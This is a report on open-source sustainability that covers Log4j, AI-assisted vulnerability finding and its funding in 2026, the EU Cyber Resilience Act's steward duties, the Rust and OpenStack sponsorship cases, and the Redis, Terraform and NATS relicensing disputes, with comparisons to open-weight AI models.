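| 10 December | Apache releases 2.15.0 ahead of schedule, and the flaw gets the maximum severity score of 10 |
| 14 December | Another flaw that lets attackers run code becomes public; version 2.16.0 fixes it |
| 18 December | A flaw that lets attackers crash a system becomes public; version 2.17.0 fixes it |
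| 28 December | A further flaw in how Log4j reads its settings becomes public; version 2.17.1 fixes it |

Apache released a public fix sixteen days after the first email. It had decided against an embargo because Log4j had too many users for the flaw to stay secret. The Board thought the WeChat post might have come from someone studying the prepared release, but could not confirm this.

Companies that had hurried to install 2.15.0 had to update three more times before the end of the month. Researchers also reported a flaw in the old Log4j 1.2, and Apache advised users to move to version 2. Within five days of the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the original flaw.

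The Cyber Safety Review Board judged that Apache had handled the flaw well. Organisations still struggled, because nobody had a list of who used Log4j and many users did not know they were using it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly sixteen years of work for one person. In its July 2022 report, the Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

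The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. When the Board reported, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also warned that nobody collects reliable figures on such attacks, so some may have gone unreported.

The developers told the Board that automated testing would have missed the flaw in 2013, though a thorough audit might have found it. The Board agreed that a focused review by someone who understood the feature's risks could have caught it. Apache had given the volunteers a procedure, but they had no reviewer with that expertise. The Board recommended more investment in open-source security and a trial of paid maintenance for critical projects.

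A foundation that repaired an AI model would have the same difficulty in reaching everyone who was still running the old weights.

### AI-found flaws in 2026

By early 2026 AI models had become very good at finding unknown flaws in software, and maintainers were receiving far more reports than they could check. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven donors represent five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a security fund also within the Linux Foundation, manage the money.

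Several of the donors build the AI models that people use to find the flaws. They are paying part of a cost that their own products have raised, and they decide how much to pay. Still, OpenSSL's old mistakes were already in the code, and finding them made the library safer because the project then had people to fix them.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and OpenSSF agreed. Kroah-Hartman wanted help with sorting and processing the reports, which OpenSSF has staff and projects to provide. A flood of reports takes up the time of people who know the code, and OpenSSL's unstaffed contracts had already shown that money can't produce such people quickly.

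Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants by then, totaling more than $20 million. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each, and completed more than 60 audits and other security engagements. Security engagements across OpenSSF led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities that year. That is useful but small compared with the 91 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's developers dealt with in a single library over three years. The count of fixes also doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were or how many users installed the fixes.

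The next donation was mostly access to a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the Linux Foundation and a group of large companies launched Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers do and fix them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026).

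The credits are more useful to a maintainer if the model can also write repairs. Zemlin reported that Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, had come to find some AI-written patches "pretty good". A person who knows the code still has to decide whether to accept each patch. Zemlin argued that AI could lighten maintainers' work and even attract new ones, but warned that attackers might gain the advantage during the transition. Both were forecasts in the spring of 2026, and Zemlin's foundation was a partner in the project.

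The arrangement also makes open-source projects depend on a closed model that Anthropic can withdraw. The code and patches stay public, but a project that organised its security work around free credits would have to pay for the model or find another tool if the credits ended.

### The EU's open-source software steward

Companies and foundations had so far supported security work voluntarily. In October 2024, the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets legally binding security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The strictest duties apply to manufacturers, meaning those who put a product on the market. The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that support free software without selling it.

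Under the Act, a steward is a legal entity, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of particular open-source products meant for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. This is narrower than the general idea of a steward, since a volunteer without a legal body cannot qualify. The Act's preamble gives "certain foundations" as examples and counts hosting code, governing a project and steering its development as support.

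A company that sells one version of a program and gives another away also has a steward's duties for the free one, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. An individual who gives software away has no duties under the Act.

Article 24 gives stewards three main duties, which OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* sets out with the legal text:

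- A steward must write and publish a security policy that encourages safe development and covers how the project handles vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act, and give them the policy if they ask for it.
- It must report flaws that attackers are already using, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and serious security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

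A steward must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, while the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notice. Reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

If these rules had applied in December 2021, Apache would probably have had to send its first warning by 10 December, the day it rushed out version 2.15.0. It might have argued that its volunteers, not the foundation, developed Log4j. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) interprets the duty as depending on the steward's own role in building the software. A foundation that only holds a trademark and runs a bank account might therefore have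 little to report.

Manufacturers have had to file these reports since 11 September 2026, but stewards do not have to until 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives the September date for stewards too, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, gives the December 2027 date. ENISA's date fits the Act, whose early start dates cover the manufacturers' reporting article but not the article on stewards. LF Energy also explains that the Linux Foundation's legal entities will act as stewards for the projects they host and file the reports, so individual projects don't need their own compliance staff. A small independent project would struggle to do this work itself.

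Stewards face no administrative fines under the Act, according to the European Commission. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act puts the duty to repair mostly on manufacturers, who must normally handle vulnerabilities in their products for at least five years and check the open-source components they build in. Stewards must encourage good handling of flaws, but the Act does not require them to supply fixes.

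So the Act alone would not have given OpenSSL its full-time developers, but it gives companies that sell products containing such libraries a stronger reason to fund those libraries. Some public money may follow, as minutes of a European Commission expert group mention a planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget.

It is unclear whether a foundation that looked after an open-weight model would count as a steward under the Act, because the Act's definition of open-source software requires openly shared source code, which an open-weight release may not include. According to Orrick, the Commission may issue guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's separate AI law.

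## Rust and OpenStack: what happens when companies withdraw

OpenSSL eventually got the paid developers it needed, but other open-source projects that had many paid developers have lost them when an employer changed its plans. The programming language Rust lost its main sponsor, Mozilla, in August 2020, six months before the Rust Foundation was created. OpenStack, software for running cloud data centres, has belonged to a neutral foundation for most of its history, and companies have joined and left the project throughout.

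### Mozilla leaves Rust

Rust is a programming language whose design prevents many memory errors, including the kind behind Heartbleed. An employee of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began Rust as a personal project in 2006, and the company assigned developers to it from 2009. When version 1.0 came out in 2015, Mozilla had a core team of nine developers working on Rust, and another 30 to 40 from elsewhere in the company contributed. The project began to govern itself that year, although Mozilla remained its financial and legal sponsor.

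On 11 August 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people, including much of the Rust team. The layoffs cut roughly a quarter of its workforce, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla lays off 250 employees* (2020). Mozilla said the pandemic had cut its revenue and made its earlier plan for the year unworkable.

A week later, the Rust Core Team tried to reassure users in *Laying the foundation for Rust's future* (2020). Rust's teams admit individuals, not employers, so the people Mozilla had laid off kept their positions. Many of those in leadership roles had also done that work in their own time. But the project had no legal name, address or bank account, and could not sign a contract.

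Members of the project had been looking into creating a foundation since 2019. The Core Team and Mozilla now announced that one would take over the trademarks and domain names of Rust, its package manager Cargo, and crates.io, the site where developers publish Rust packages. Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla announced the Rust Foundation in February 2021.

### What happened to activity

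*Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) measures how Mozilla's exit affected the rest of the Rust ecosystem. An anchor sponsor is a company that launches a technology on which many others then build. The dataset covers nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 projects from 2015 to 2022. The main analysis covers the 110 weeks from January 2019 to 8 February 2021 and excludes automated accounts, as well as people and projects with only one commit. That left almost two million commits.

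They used an event study, much like Walden's analysis of OpenSSL, with one trend line before the layoffs and another after. They took the logarithm of each weekly count, so the results can be read roughly as percentages, and adjusted for the month because people write less code around Christmas and in the summer.

| Weekly count | Immediate change | Growth per week before | Growth per week after |
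|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | −9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | −13% | 1.0% | No clear change |
| New developers | −9%, weakly significant | 0.6% | −0.4% |
| New projects | −9% | 0.8% | −0.1% |
| Departing developers | No clear change | 0.9% | No clear change |
| Abandoned projects | No clear change | 1.0% | No clear change |

Rust kept growing, but its growth rate fell from 0.9% a week (about 60% a year) to 0.3% a week (about 17% a year). Twenty weeks after the layoffs, commits were about 19% below their earlier trend, and the numbers of new developers and new projects were each more than 20% below theirs.

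Németh and Wachs also grouped developers by how closely they had worked with Mozilla's developers. Commits by the Mozilla group fell by about half but returned to trend within 20 weeks, presumably because many of its members found other jobs that used Rust or kept contributing unpaid. People who had worked on the same projects as Mozilla developers made 17% fewer commits. Those at least three steps away in the collaboration network made 27% fewer, and their activity kept shrinking. Németh and Wachs conclude that committed contributors stayed while distant ones gradually left.

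The way the groups were built probably exaggerates that drift. They are based only on collaborations from before the layoffs, so they exclude anyone who joined later. Every community loses some members each month, so a group closed to newcomers will shrink even if nothing unusual happens. Casual contributors probably leave fastest, which would make the most distant group shrink most.

Their other comparison supports this suspicion. It splits developers into those who worked mostly office hours and those who worked mostly evenings and weekends, and these groups do include newcomers. Commits fell by 11% in the first group and 7% in the second, much less than in the network groups. The overall rate at which people left Rust did not clearly change either, while the evidence that fewer people joined is stronger.

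### Why the drop was larger than Mozilla's share

In the first half of 2020, the 92 Mozilla developers whom Németh and Wachs could identify by email address made 1.1% of all commits to Rust packages. They made 1.7% of commits to the most downloaded tenth of packages, so they worked on somewhat more important code. Because they halved their commits, they account for about half a percentage point of the 9% drop in total commits.

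The email method would miss an employee who always used a private address, but Mozilla's true share would have to be many times larger than measured to explain the whole drop. Most of the drop came from people Mozilla had never employed.

Németh and Wachs think Mozilla's support was a signal. Someone choosing a language for a new project wants to know that it will still be maintained in five years, and a respected company employing people to work on it is some evidence of that. When Mozilla withdrew, newcomers became warier. People who had already spent years on Rust had more to lose by leaving and knew the project well enough not to need the signal.

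They illustrated this with a simulation of 5,000 developers. Each developer has a random level of interest, a bonus while the sponsor is present, and extra interest that builds up with time. When the sponsor leaves, fewer people join and established members mostly stay, as in the Rust data. But the explanation is built into the simulation. With the values they chose, the bonus raises the share of invited newcomers who join from 50% to 84%, so removing it has to cut recruitment. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is consistent, but it does not show that the explanation is correct.

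Better support comes from research on the database MySQL, covered in *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of 92 papers. Outside contributions rose after Sun Microsystems bought MySQL and fell after Oracle took over Sun, partly because contributors saw Sun as a friend of open source and Oracle as the opposite. MySQL had a corporate owner throughout, so the change in contributions probably reflects the owner's reputation.

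The pandemic is the most serious rival explanation for Rust's shortfall in activity. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that people had been creating 25% more open-source projects since April 2020 than a year earlier. *When the Open Source Community Meets COVID-19* (2020) found that contributors became more active as the virus spread in March. If lockdown temporarily boosted activity in Rust, the trend before August was too steep, and Németh and Wachs compared later activity with a level Rust would not have reached anyway.

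The boost could cause this error even if it did not end on the day of the layoffs. GitHub's figures show that the extra activity had already faded by July among developers in Japan but lasted longer in Britain. If the extra activity in Rust had also begun to fade, the trend line would overshoot in August and the model would show a sudden drop. The adjustment for months cannot correct this because the data contain only one pandemic spring.

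The study covers only Rust, so it does not show whether another young language's growth slowed in the same weeks, which would make Mozilla a poor explanation. A shortage of reviewers may also have played a part, since pull requests, which someone else has to check, fell more sharply than commits. Mozilla's exit probably did discourage newcomers, and the MySQL case makes that more believable, but the 9% is not a precise measure of the effect. *The Pitfalls of Centralized Sponsorship of Decentralized Innovation Communities* (Németh and Wachs, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported almost the same immediate drop, 9.4%, but a smaller decline in the weekly trend, 0.4 instead of 0.6 percentage points.

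The study measures the effect of the sponsor's exit. It does not show whether the Rust Foundation helped, because its main analysis ends in the month the foundation launched. It also does not clearly show how Rust would have done without a foundation, because the Core Team promised one a week after the layoffs. Németh and Wachs add that Rust might have fared worse if Mozilla had left in 2017. By late 2020, enough other companies used the language to hire many of the people who had been laid off.

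### Who pays for Rust now

Rust has become more widely used since the Rust Foundation began. Hundreds of companies run it in production, and since late 2022 developers have been able to write parts of the Linux kernel in it. The foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists income of $5.1 million, up from $4.3 million in 2024. The chip designer Arm joined as a Platinum member in 2025, and the foundation keeps at least six months' spending in reserve.

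The Rust Foundation spent $4.7 million in 2025, including $2.7 million on the Rust project and its community. That money pays for servers, grants and a small staff who look after security and run crates.io, Rust's package registry. In May 2026, the foundation announced that it had joined other package registries in a working group on their rising costs. Together, such registries served close to ten trillion downloads in 2025.

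According to estimates that Zhang, Stol and colleagues (2026) cite in *Contributions, Collaborations, and Transitions*, over 90% of Rust contributors are volunteers, and paid contributors make 28% of the commits. They found that paid developers are more likely to become long-term contributors, and that online discussions about volunteers taking company jobs to work on Rust contained a good deal of anger and fear.

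In August 2026, the Rust Foundation began paying for maintenance itself on a larger scale. In *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*, it named one full-time and three half-time maintainers, who will work for a year, and two people with smaller grants. Google, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the Rust project's Leadership Council gave a total of $350,000. A full-time post costs $120,000, so if a half-time post costs half that, the four posts cost about $300,000.

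Four people from the project choose whom to fund, so the donors do not formally pick their own maintainers. The separation is incomplete, because one of the four, Niko Matsakis, works for Amazon Web Services and helped to secure its donation. The scheme also pays for the equivalent of only two and a half full-time developers, whereas Mozilla had a core team of nine in 2015.

The foundation also did not settle arguments over who runs the project. In November 2021, nine months after the foundation launched, Rust's entire moderation team resigned, saying that the Core Team answered only to itself. Shortly before, one Rust member had complained that the Core Team dismissed concerns about a company's involvement. The foundation held the trademarks, but the people with authority over the code and the community still had to agree on how to use that authority.

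### Company turnover in OpenStack

OpenStack depends far more on companies than Rust does. The hosting company Rackspace and NASA started it, and more than 200 firms, many of them competitors, later worked on it under the OpenStack Foundation. It consists of hundreds of smaller projects, each with its own function, such as networking or storage.

*Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) covers 18 versions of the project, up to August 2018, and counts 490 participating companies. In a typical version, company employees made up about 80% of the developers and wrote about 90% of the commits. Even routine bug fixes came mostly from companies.

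More than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in any given version later withdrew. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that about 12% of the companies active in one version had left by the next. At that rate, half would be gone after five or six versions, or about three years at two versions a year. In the later versions, more companies left than joined.

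Companies usually left for their own business reasons, having either got what they wanted from OpenStack or given up on getting it. A developer at Aeode, for example, said the firm's attempt to build a public cloud had failed. Other firms moved to a rival. Citrix dropped its own version of OpenStack to concentrate on the competing CloudStack, according to *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016), though some of its developers kept contributing to OpenStack. Companies that contributed more code were less likely to leave, so the typical departure took away less work than the average member contributed.

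### Dominance and survival

A company's departure does the most harm when that company has been doing nearly all the work. *A Questionnaire about the Impact of Company's Domination on FLOSS Community* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2017) defined domination as the leading company's share of the commits, or of the developers, in each version of a project. *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) borrowed a measure that economists use to show how far one firm controls a market, and found domination in over 73% of OpenStack's code repositories. In each version, about a quarter of the companies dominated at least one repository.

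They also found that dominated projects were significantly less likely to survive. One example is quark, a networking project that Rackspace launched in OpenStack's seventh version. Rackspace withdrew in the fifteenth, and quark has been inactive since.

Domination by one company may partly be a result of a project's decline. One of the study's five patterns of domination is "last remaining", in which a company dominates a project because the others have already left. Such a project may be failing for unrelated reasons, even though the last company looks responsible. The "early incubation" pattern is also hard to treat as a warning, because a company does most of the early work on nearly every project it starts.

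There is some evidence that one company's dominance of a project discourages others from taking part. Of 34 OpenStack developers who answered a survey, 18 thought dominance was associated with fewer companies taking part. Some said that smaller firms worried about becoming free labour for the main sponsor. Projects with a wider variety of companies also attract more volunteers. Zhang, He and Zhou suggest that a foundation should watch any project in which one company's share passes 50%, and look for other firms to join if the project is important. They call 50% an empirical value. About 70% of OpenStack's projects depend mainly on one company, so the foundation would have to choose carefully which ones to help.

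The number of companies writing code for OpenStack fell from 222 in its fourteenth version to 86 in its twenty-fourth, while its use grew over roughly the same period. The *2022 User Survey Report* (2022) from the OpenInfra Foundation, which now looks after OpenStack, reported a record 40 million processor cores running the software. Many of its users contribute nothing. In OpenStack's *Analysis of 2023 User Survey Feedback*, 41 of the 76 organisations that answered a question about what stopped them from contributing more maintenance work named a lack of resources.

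The project survived the departures, and developers still publish new versions, including one in 2026. But the departures left it dependent on fewer companies, and work on some of its smaller parts stopped.

### What a foundation can keep

The foundations' legal form allowed them to hold shared assets, but not to make companies keep paying their engineers. OpenStack's name and code stayed under shared control as companies joined and left, and Rust's trademarks moved out of a company that could no longer support the language. Rust kept most of its contributors before it had a foundation, while OpenStack lost more than half of its contributing companies despite having a foundation.

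Neither project is typical, since *Myth* (2024) found that only 27% of projects whose core developers had left attracted new ones and carried on. The survivors tended to be older and to have more contributors. Rust and OpenStack had both advantages, and Rust also benefited from many employers wanting people who knew it.

Engineers who work on AI models are also in demand, but they can't train the next model on a home computer, whereas a Rust developer who lost a job at Mozilla could submit a patch from one the next day. Thousands of people outside Mozilla also contributed commits to Rust. A model that one company trains alone would be past the 50% warning line from the start, and a foundation that took it over would have no other companies already sharing the work.

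## Redis, Terraform and NATS: who controls a project's name and licence

Mozilla stopped paying for most of its work on Rust but left the licence alone. A sponsor can also keep its engineers on a project but change the licence so that the next version is no longer open. HashiCorp did this in August 2023 to Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, and the company Redis did it in March 2024 to the database of the same name. Both times, outsiders continued the last open version under a new name at the Linux Foundation. In 2025 the company Synadia tried to take back NATS, a messaging system it had given to a foundation seven years earlier.

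### How one company can change the licence

Programmers, or their employers, own the copyright in the code they write. Companies that run open-source projects often ask outside contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement, which can give the company the right to publish their code under different terms later. Other projects ask only for a developer certificate of origin, which states that the contributor is entitled to submit the code and gives the company no extra rights.

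If nobody has collected these rights, relicensing a large project is close to impossible. The Linux Foundation's *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* calls it "impracticable (and perhaps, laughable)" to get every copyright owner of the Linux kernel to accept a restrictive licence. PostgreSQL, a database with thousands of contributors, has the same protection, according to *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026). Kafka, a data-streaming system at Apache, is also protected. When Confluent, the company founded by Kafka's creators, changed its licences in December 2018, it could do so only for the tools around Kafka that it owned.

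These protections are weaker if the project has a permissive licence. Redis used the BSD licence, which, like Apache 2.0, lets anyone build the code into a product with stricter terms. Any company could therefore have made a closed version of Redis without asking the contributors, but only the trademark's owner could call it Redis. The owner was the company that wanted to change the licence, so the people who stayed with the open code had to find another name.

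HashiCorp chose the Business Source License for Terraform. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) explains that anyone may read, copy and change code under this licence, but needs the owner's approval to use it in production. Each version becomes open source after four years, or sooner if the owner chooses. Owners can grant exceptions in advance, so that most users notice no difference and only competitors have to pay or stop using the software.

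The licence change applies only to new versions. Earlier versions stay under the old licence, so anyone can fork the last of them. Valkey, the main fork of Redis, began from version 7.2.4.

### Three projects and their forks

Companies usually relicense because they want more income from software that others, especially large cloud providers, also sell. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved off open licences since 2018. Foster cites the researcher Riehle, who argues that a company needs the goodwill of open source less once its product has found a market. Similarly, in Jamison and Yu's model of open weights, an owner has less reason to be open as its models improve. But relicensing may not bring in more income. Foster also cites the analyst firm RedMonk, which examined several companies that had relicensed and found no evidence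 that the change had affected their financial results.

Foster compared three projects with their forks: Terraform, Redis and Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies build into their websites and software. The study counts commits and lines of code for the year before and the year after each licence change, except for Redis, where only six months had passed. Foster identified contributors' employers from their profiles and email addresses, then looked up the regular contributors by hand. Regular contributors were those who made at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch, or at least five for Terraform and Redis.

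| Project and date of new licence | Regular contributors before | Regular contributors after | Regular outsiders' share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, 3 February 2021 | 67 employees, 3 outsiders | 65 employees, 2 outsiders | 1% before, 1% after |
| Terraform, 10 August 2023 | 21 employees, 2 outsiders | 24 employees, 2 outsiders | 1% before, 1% after |
| Redis, 20 March 2024 | 6 employees, 12 outsiders | 7 employees, no outsiders | 54% before, 0% after |

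Elasticsearch and Terraform had hardly any outside developers, so their licence changes mostly affected users, who had to decide at short notice whether they could accept the new terms.

Redis lost all its regular outside contributors after the company behind it dropped the BSD licence, which it had promised in a 2018 blog post to keep permanently. These contributors worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, and had made almost twice as many commits as the company's own staff. A few finished work they had already started before leaving. The company's employees then made nearly as many commits in six months as in the whole previous year, but total commits still fell from about 49 a month to about 35.

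The forks started with very different groups of people:

| Fork | First owner | Contributors | Largest contributor of new lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch, from Elasticsearch (April 2021) | Amazon | 9 regulars in the first year, 7 of them at Amazon | Amazon, 80% |
| OpenTofu, from Terraform (September 2023) | Linux Foundation | 31 people at 11 organisations in the first year | Spacelift, 55% |
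| Valkey, from Redis (March 2024) | Linux Foundation | 29 people at 10 companies in the first six months | Google, 41%, mostly from two reformatting changes |

Valkey had the easiest start because 18 of its 29 contributors had already worked on Redis. Together the 29 made about 440 commits in six months, roughly twice as many as Redis had in the same period, although some of Valkey's commits presumably just renamed things.

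Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service and wanted to continue. A former Elastic employee and an Amazon developer who already knew the code well were among those who moved from Elasticsearch to OpenSearch.

None of OpenTofu's developers had contributed to Terraform. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but far fewer wrote any code. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half the new lines. Research on OpenStack suggests that a foundation should start to watch a project when one company's share reaches 50%, and OpenTofu began above that level.

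### What three cases can show

Foster concludes that the forks had a wider mix of organisations than the original projects, especially when they started at a neutral foundation. The contrast between Redis and Valkey is so large that it is hard to dispute, but other parts of the comparison are less certain.

The contributor counts for the forks are less strict than those for the original projects. Foster describes the 29 people at Valkey as having made five or more commits each, but two of them, both at Samsung, made only five between them, so fewer than 29 people met that minimum. The minimum seems to apply to each company rather than each person.

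Whether OpenSearch's contributors became more diverse also depends on the measure. Between its first year and 2023–24, the share of new lines written by Amazon's regular contributors fell from 80% to 63%, which Foster reads as growing diversity. But their share of commits rose from 34% to 49%. The number of regular contributors from Amazon grew from 7 to 40, while the number from outside grew from 2 to 6.

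The study also cannot show that a foundation causes employer diversity. Groups of companies started OpenTofu and Valkey and then took them to the Linux Foundation, so the mix of employers came first. OpenSearch would be a better test, because Amazon ran it alone for more than three years before handing it to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, but Foster's data end on the day of the move.

The three cases are also unusual, since most companies that relicense a project apparently don't face a serious rival built from their own code. Foster found only two other lasting forks among the relicensed projects, and both were of software relicensed by the same companies: OpenSearch Dashboards, from Elastic's Kibana, and OpenBao, from HashiCorp's Vault. MongoDB, which started the wave of relicensing in 2018, never had a lasting fork.

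Redict, a failed fork of Redis, helps to explain why. The programmer Drew DeVault launched it in March 2024 from the same version that Valkey used. To protect it against future relicensing, he gave it a copyleft licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep them open. DeVault shut Redict down in November 2026 because it had not attracted a large enough community, and advised users to move to Valkey, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026). Valkey had large companies paying developers who knew the code. The comparison isn't perfect, since the licences differed and Valkey drew away people who might otherwise have joined Redict.

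### The projects in 2026

Two of the three companies, Elastic and Redis, have returned to an open licence. Elastic added the AGPL, a copyleft licence that also covers software offered over a network, on 29 August 2024, and Redis added it on 1 May 2025. Both kept their restrictive licences as alternatives. InfluxData, which makes the database InfluxDB, went back to permissive licences in January 2025. HashiCorp had not reversed its decision on Terraform by March 2026, according to the dates in a talk by Foster (2026), *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*.

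There is only thin evidence that forks lead companies to return to open licences. Terraform stayed closed despite having a fork, while InfluxDB reopened without a lasting one, by Foster's count. Elastic took three and a half years to return to an open licence. DeVault doesn't trust Redis's return because the company still uses a contributor licence agreement that could let it relicense again.

Valkey has continued to grow. By the same loose count as before, it had 52 contributors at 13 companies in its first full year, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. Its technical committee has nine members from eight employers, including two from Amazon's cloud division, according to Valkey's *Leadership* page. Pham (2026) reported in *ValkeyConf 2026*, on the project's own blog, that the number of contributors had nearly doubled in 2026. Developers using AI tools also proposed about three times as many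 lines of code as before, and the maintainers were struggling to review them all. The US government's Cloud.gov platform is replacing Redis with Valkey and has told existing users to move by 15 January 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026).

Both the original and the fork remain in use in all three cases. Foster used stars and copies on GitHub as a rough measure of popularity and found that the relicensed projects lost some users to their forks. The loss was larger where the fork started at a foundation.

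### Synadia tries to take back NATS

HashiCorp and Redis relicensed projects that they controlled. NATS, which lets programs send messages to one another, had been hosted since 2018 by CNCF, the foundation that also hosts Kubernetes. Synadia, the company run by NATS's creator Derek Collison, had promised in writing to hand over the trademark, as CNCF requires of every project.

The transfer stalled because Major League Baseball objected to the name, which is also the nickname of the Washington Nationals. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), CNCF paid for lawyers and rejected a settlement that would have limited the community's use of the name. It then told Synadia that the company could either rename the open project and keep "NATS" as its own brand, or settle with the league and then transfer the trademark. Synadia chose to settle, and CNCF reimbursed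 it $10,000 for legal costs, but Synadia never transferred the trademark.

Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage* reports that CNCF went five years without realising that it did not own the NATS trademark. Collison later told Runtime that Synadia had thought it had to hand over the trademark only when NATS graduated, which is CNCF's highest level of maturity. Chris Aniszczyk, CNCF's chief technology officer, told Runtime that the foundation had assumed its members would follow the rules.

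In March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded that CNCF hand over the NATS web domain and code repository within two weeks. Synadia planned to leave CNCF, take "complete and exclusive governance" of the project, and put future versions of the NATS server under the Business Source License. CNCF refused and made the dispute public on 24 April.

Synadia's best argument, made by Collison (2025) in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, was that the company and its predecessor had paid for about 97% of contributions to the server, and that the most active outside contributor ranked only 22nd. Some companies that relied on NATS had stopped paying once it was stable and well documented. Collison also feared that CNCF would archive the project, and promised that an Apache-licensed version of the server would always exist. The Stack's *We want it back* reported Synadia's complaint that NATS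 had "failed to thrive" at CNCF. heise's opinion piece *Is a split imminent?* agreed that CNCF had failed to involve more of the community in seven years.

CNCF replied that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS, and that it had spent over $90,000 on two security audits alone. It also said that Synadia had agreed to the trademark policy in its membership contract, which Synadia's lawyers called "too vague" to apply. Synadia was free to build a proprietary product from NATS as long as it used another name. Companies had forked CNCF projects under new names before, as Grafana did in 2022 when it turned its fork of Cortex into a separate project called Mimir.

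The two sides' figures are compatible, because Collison counted contributions to the server and CNCF counted every organisation that had ever contributed to the project. If Collison's figure is roughly right, CNCF would have had great trouble running NATS without Synadia. CNCF seems to have known this, since it called for new maintainers. But Synadia's legal position on the name looks weak, because it had made a written promise and accepted the reimbursement.

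CNCF asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's NATS registrations, and the two sides settled within a week. CNCF (2025) announced on 1 May that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation and continue to maintain the project. CNCF would keep the domain and the repositories, and NATS would stay under the Apache licence. Synadia must use a new name for any proprietary version of the server it makes.

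NATS graduated on 10 November 2026, with more than 2,000 companies using it, according to CNCF (2026). But it still relies on Synadia. *Data center telemetry runs on NATS as it graduates from CNCF* (Stevens, 2026) quotes two NATS maintainers at CNCF's conference that week, and both work at Synadia.

The Apache licence alone would not have protected NATS, since it lets anyone make a closed version. CNCF could resist because it already controlled the domain and repositories and had a strong claim to the name. It would have been in a stronger position if it had required the trademark before accepting the project.

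A foundation can own a project's name without controlling everything its users depend on. Linkerd, another CNCF project, kept its open licence, but its sponsor Buoyant began charging for ready-made stable releases. Users who didn't pay could still get the code, but they had to prepare stable releases themselves.

### Forking a model line

The successful forks had an old version that worked, people able to develop it further, and companies with a reason to pay them. An abandoned model line could meet the first condition, but the other two would be much harder to meet.

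The Qwen and Llama licences both allow forks, though Llama's has conditions. A fork of Qwen would start with a model as good as Alibaba's last open version, as Valkey started out equal to Redis.

After that, the fork would need people who could improve the model. OpenTofu's developers had never worked on Terraform, but they could learn how it worked by reading the code. Outsiders who have fine-tuned Qwen know how it behaves, but they can't learn from the weights how Alibaba selected its training data or ran the training. Only Alibaba's employees and the engineers who have left for other companies know that. A fully open model would solve only part of this problem, because outsiders would still need a team and computing power.

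The companies most likely to pay for a fork of an open model are those that sell access to such models, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. But Amazon could start OpenSearch with seven regular developers, while a model fork's backers would have to buy enough computing power for a pre-training run before they had anything new to sell.

Companies that host Qwen could also switch to a different model. Customers with software built for Redis needed a replacement that worked the same way, and a Redict user can now move to Valkey by replacing the package and moving one settings file. A company that hosts Qwen can start hosting DeepSeek's models instead, which is probably much cheaper than training a successor. The case for paying for a successor would be strongest if several Chinese companies stopped publishing weights at about the same time, because there would then be few models to switch to.

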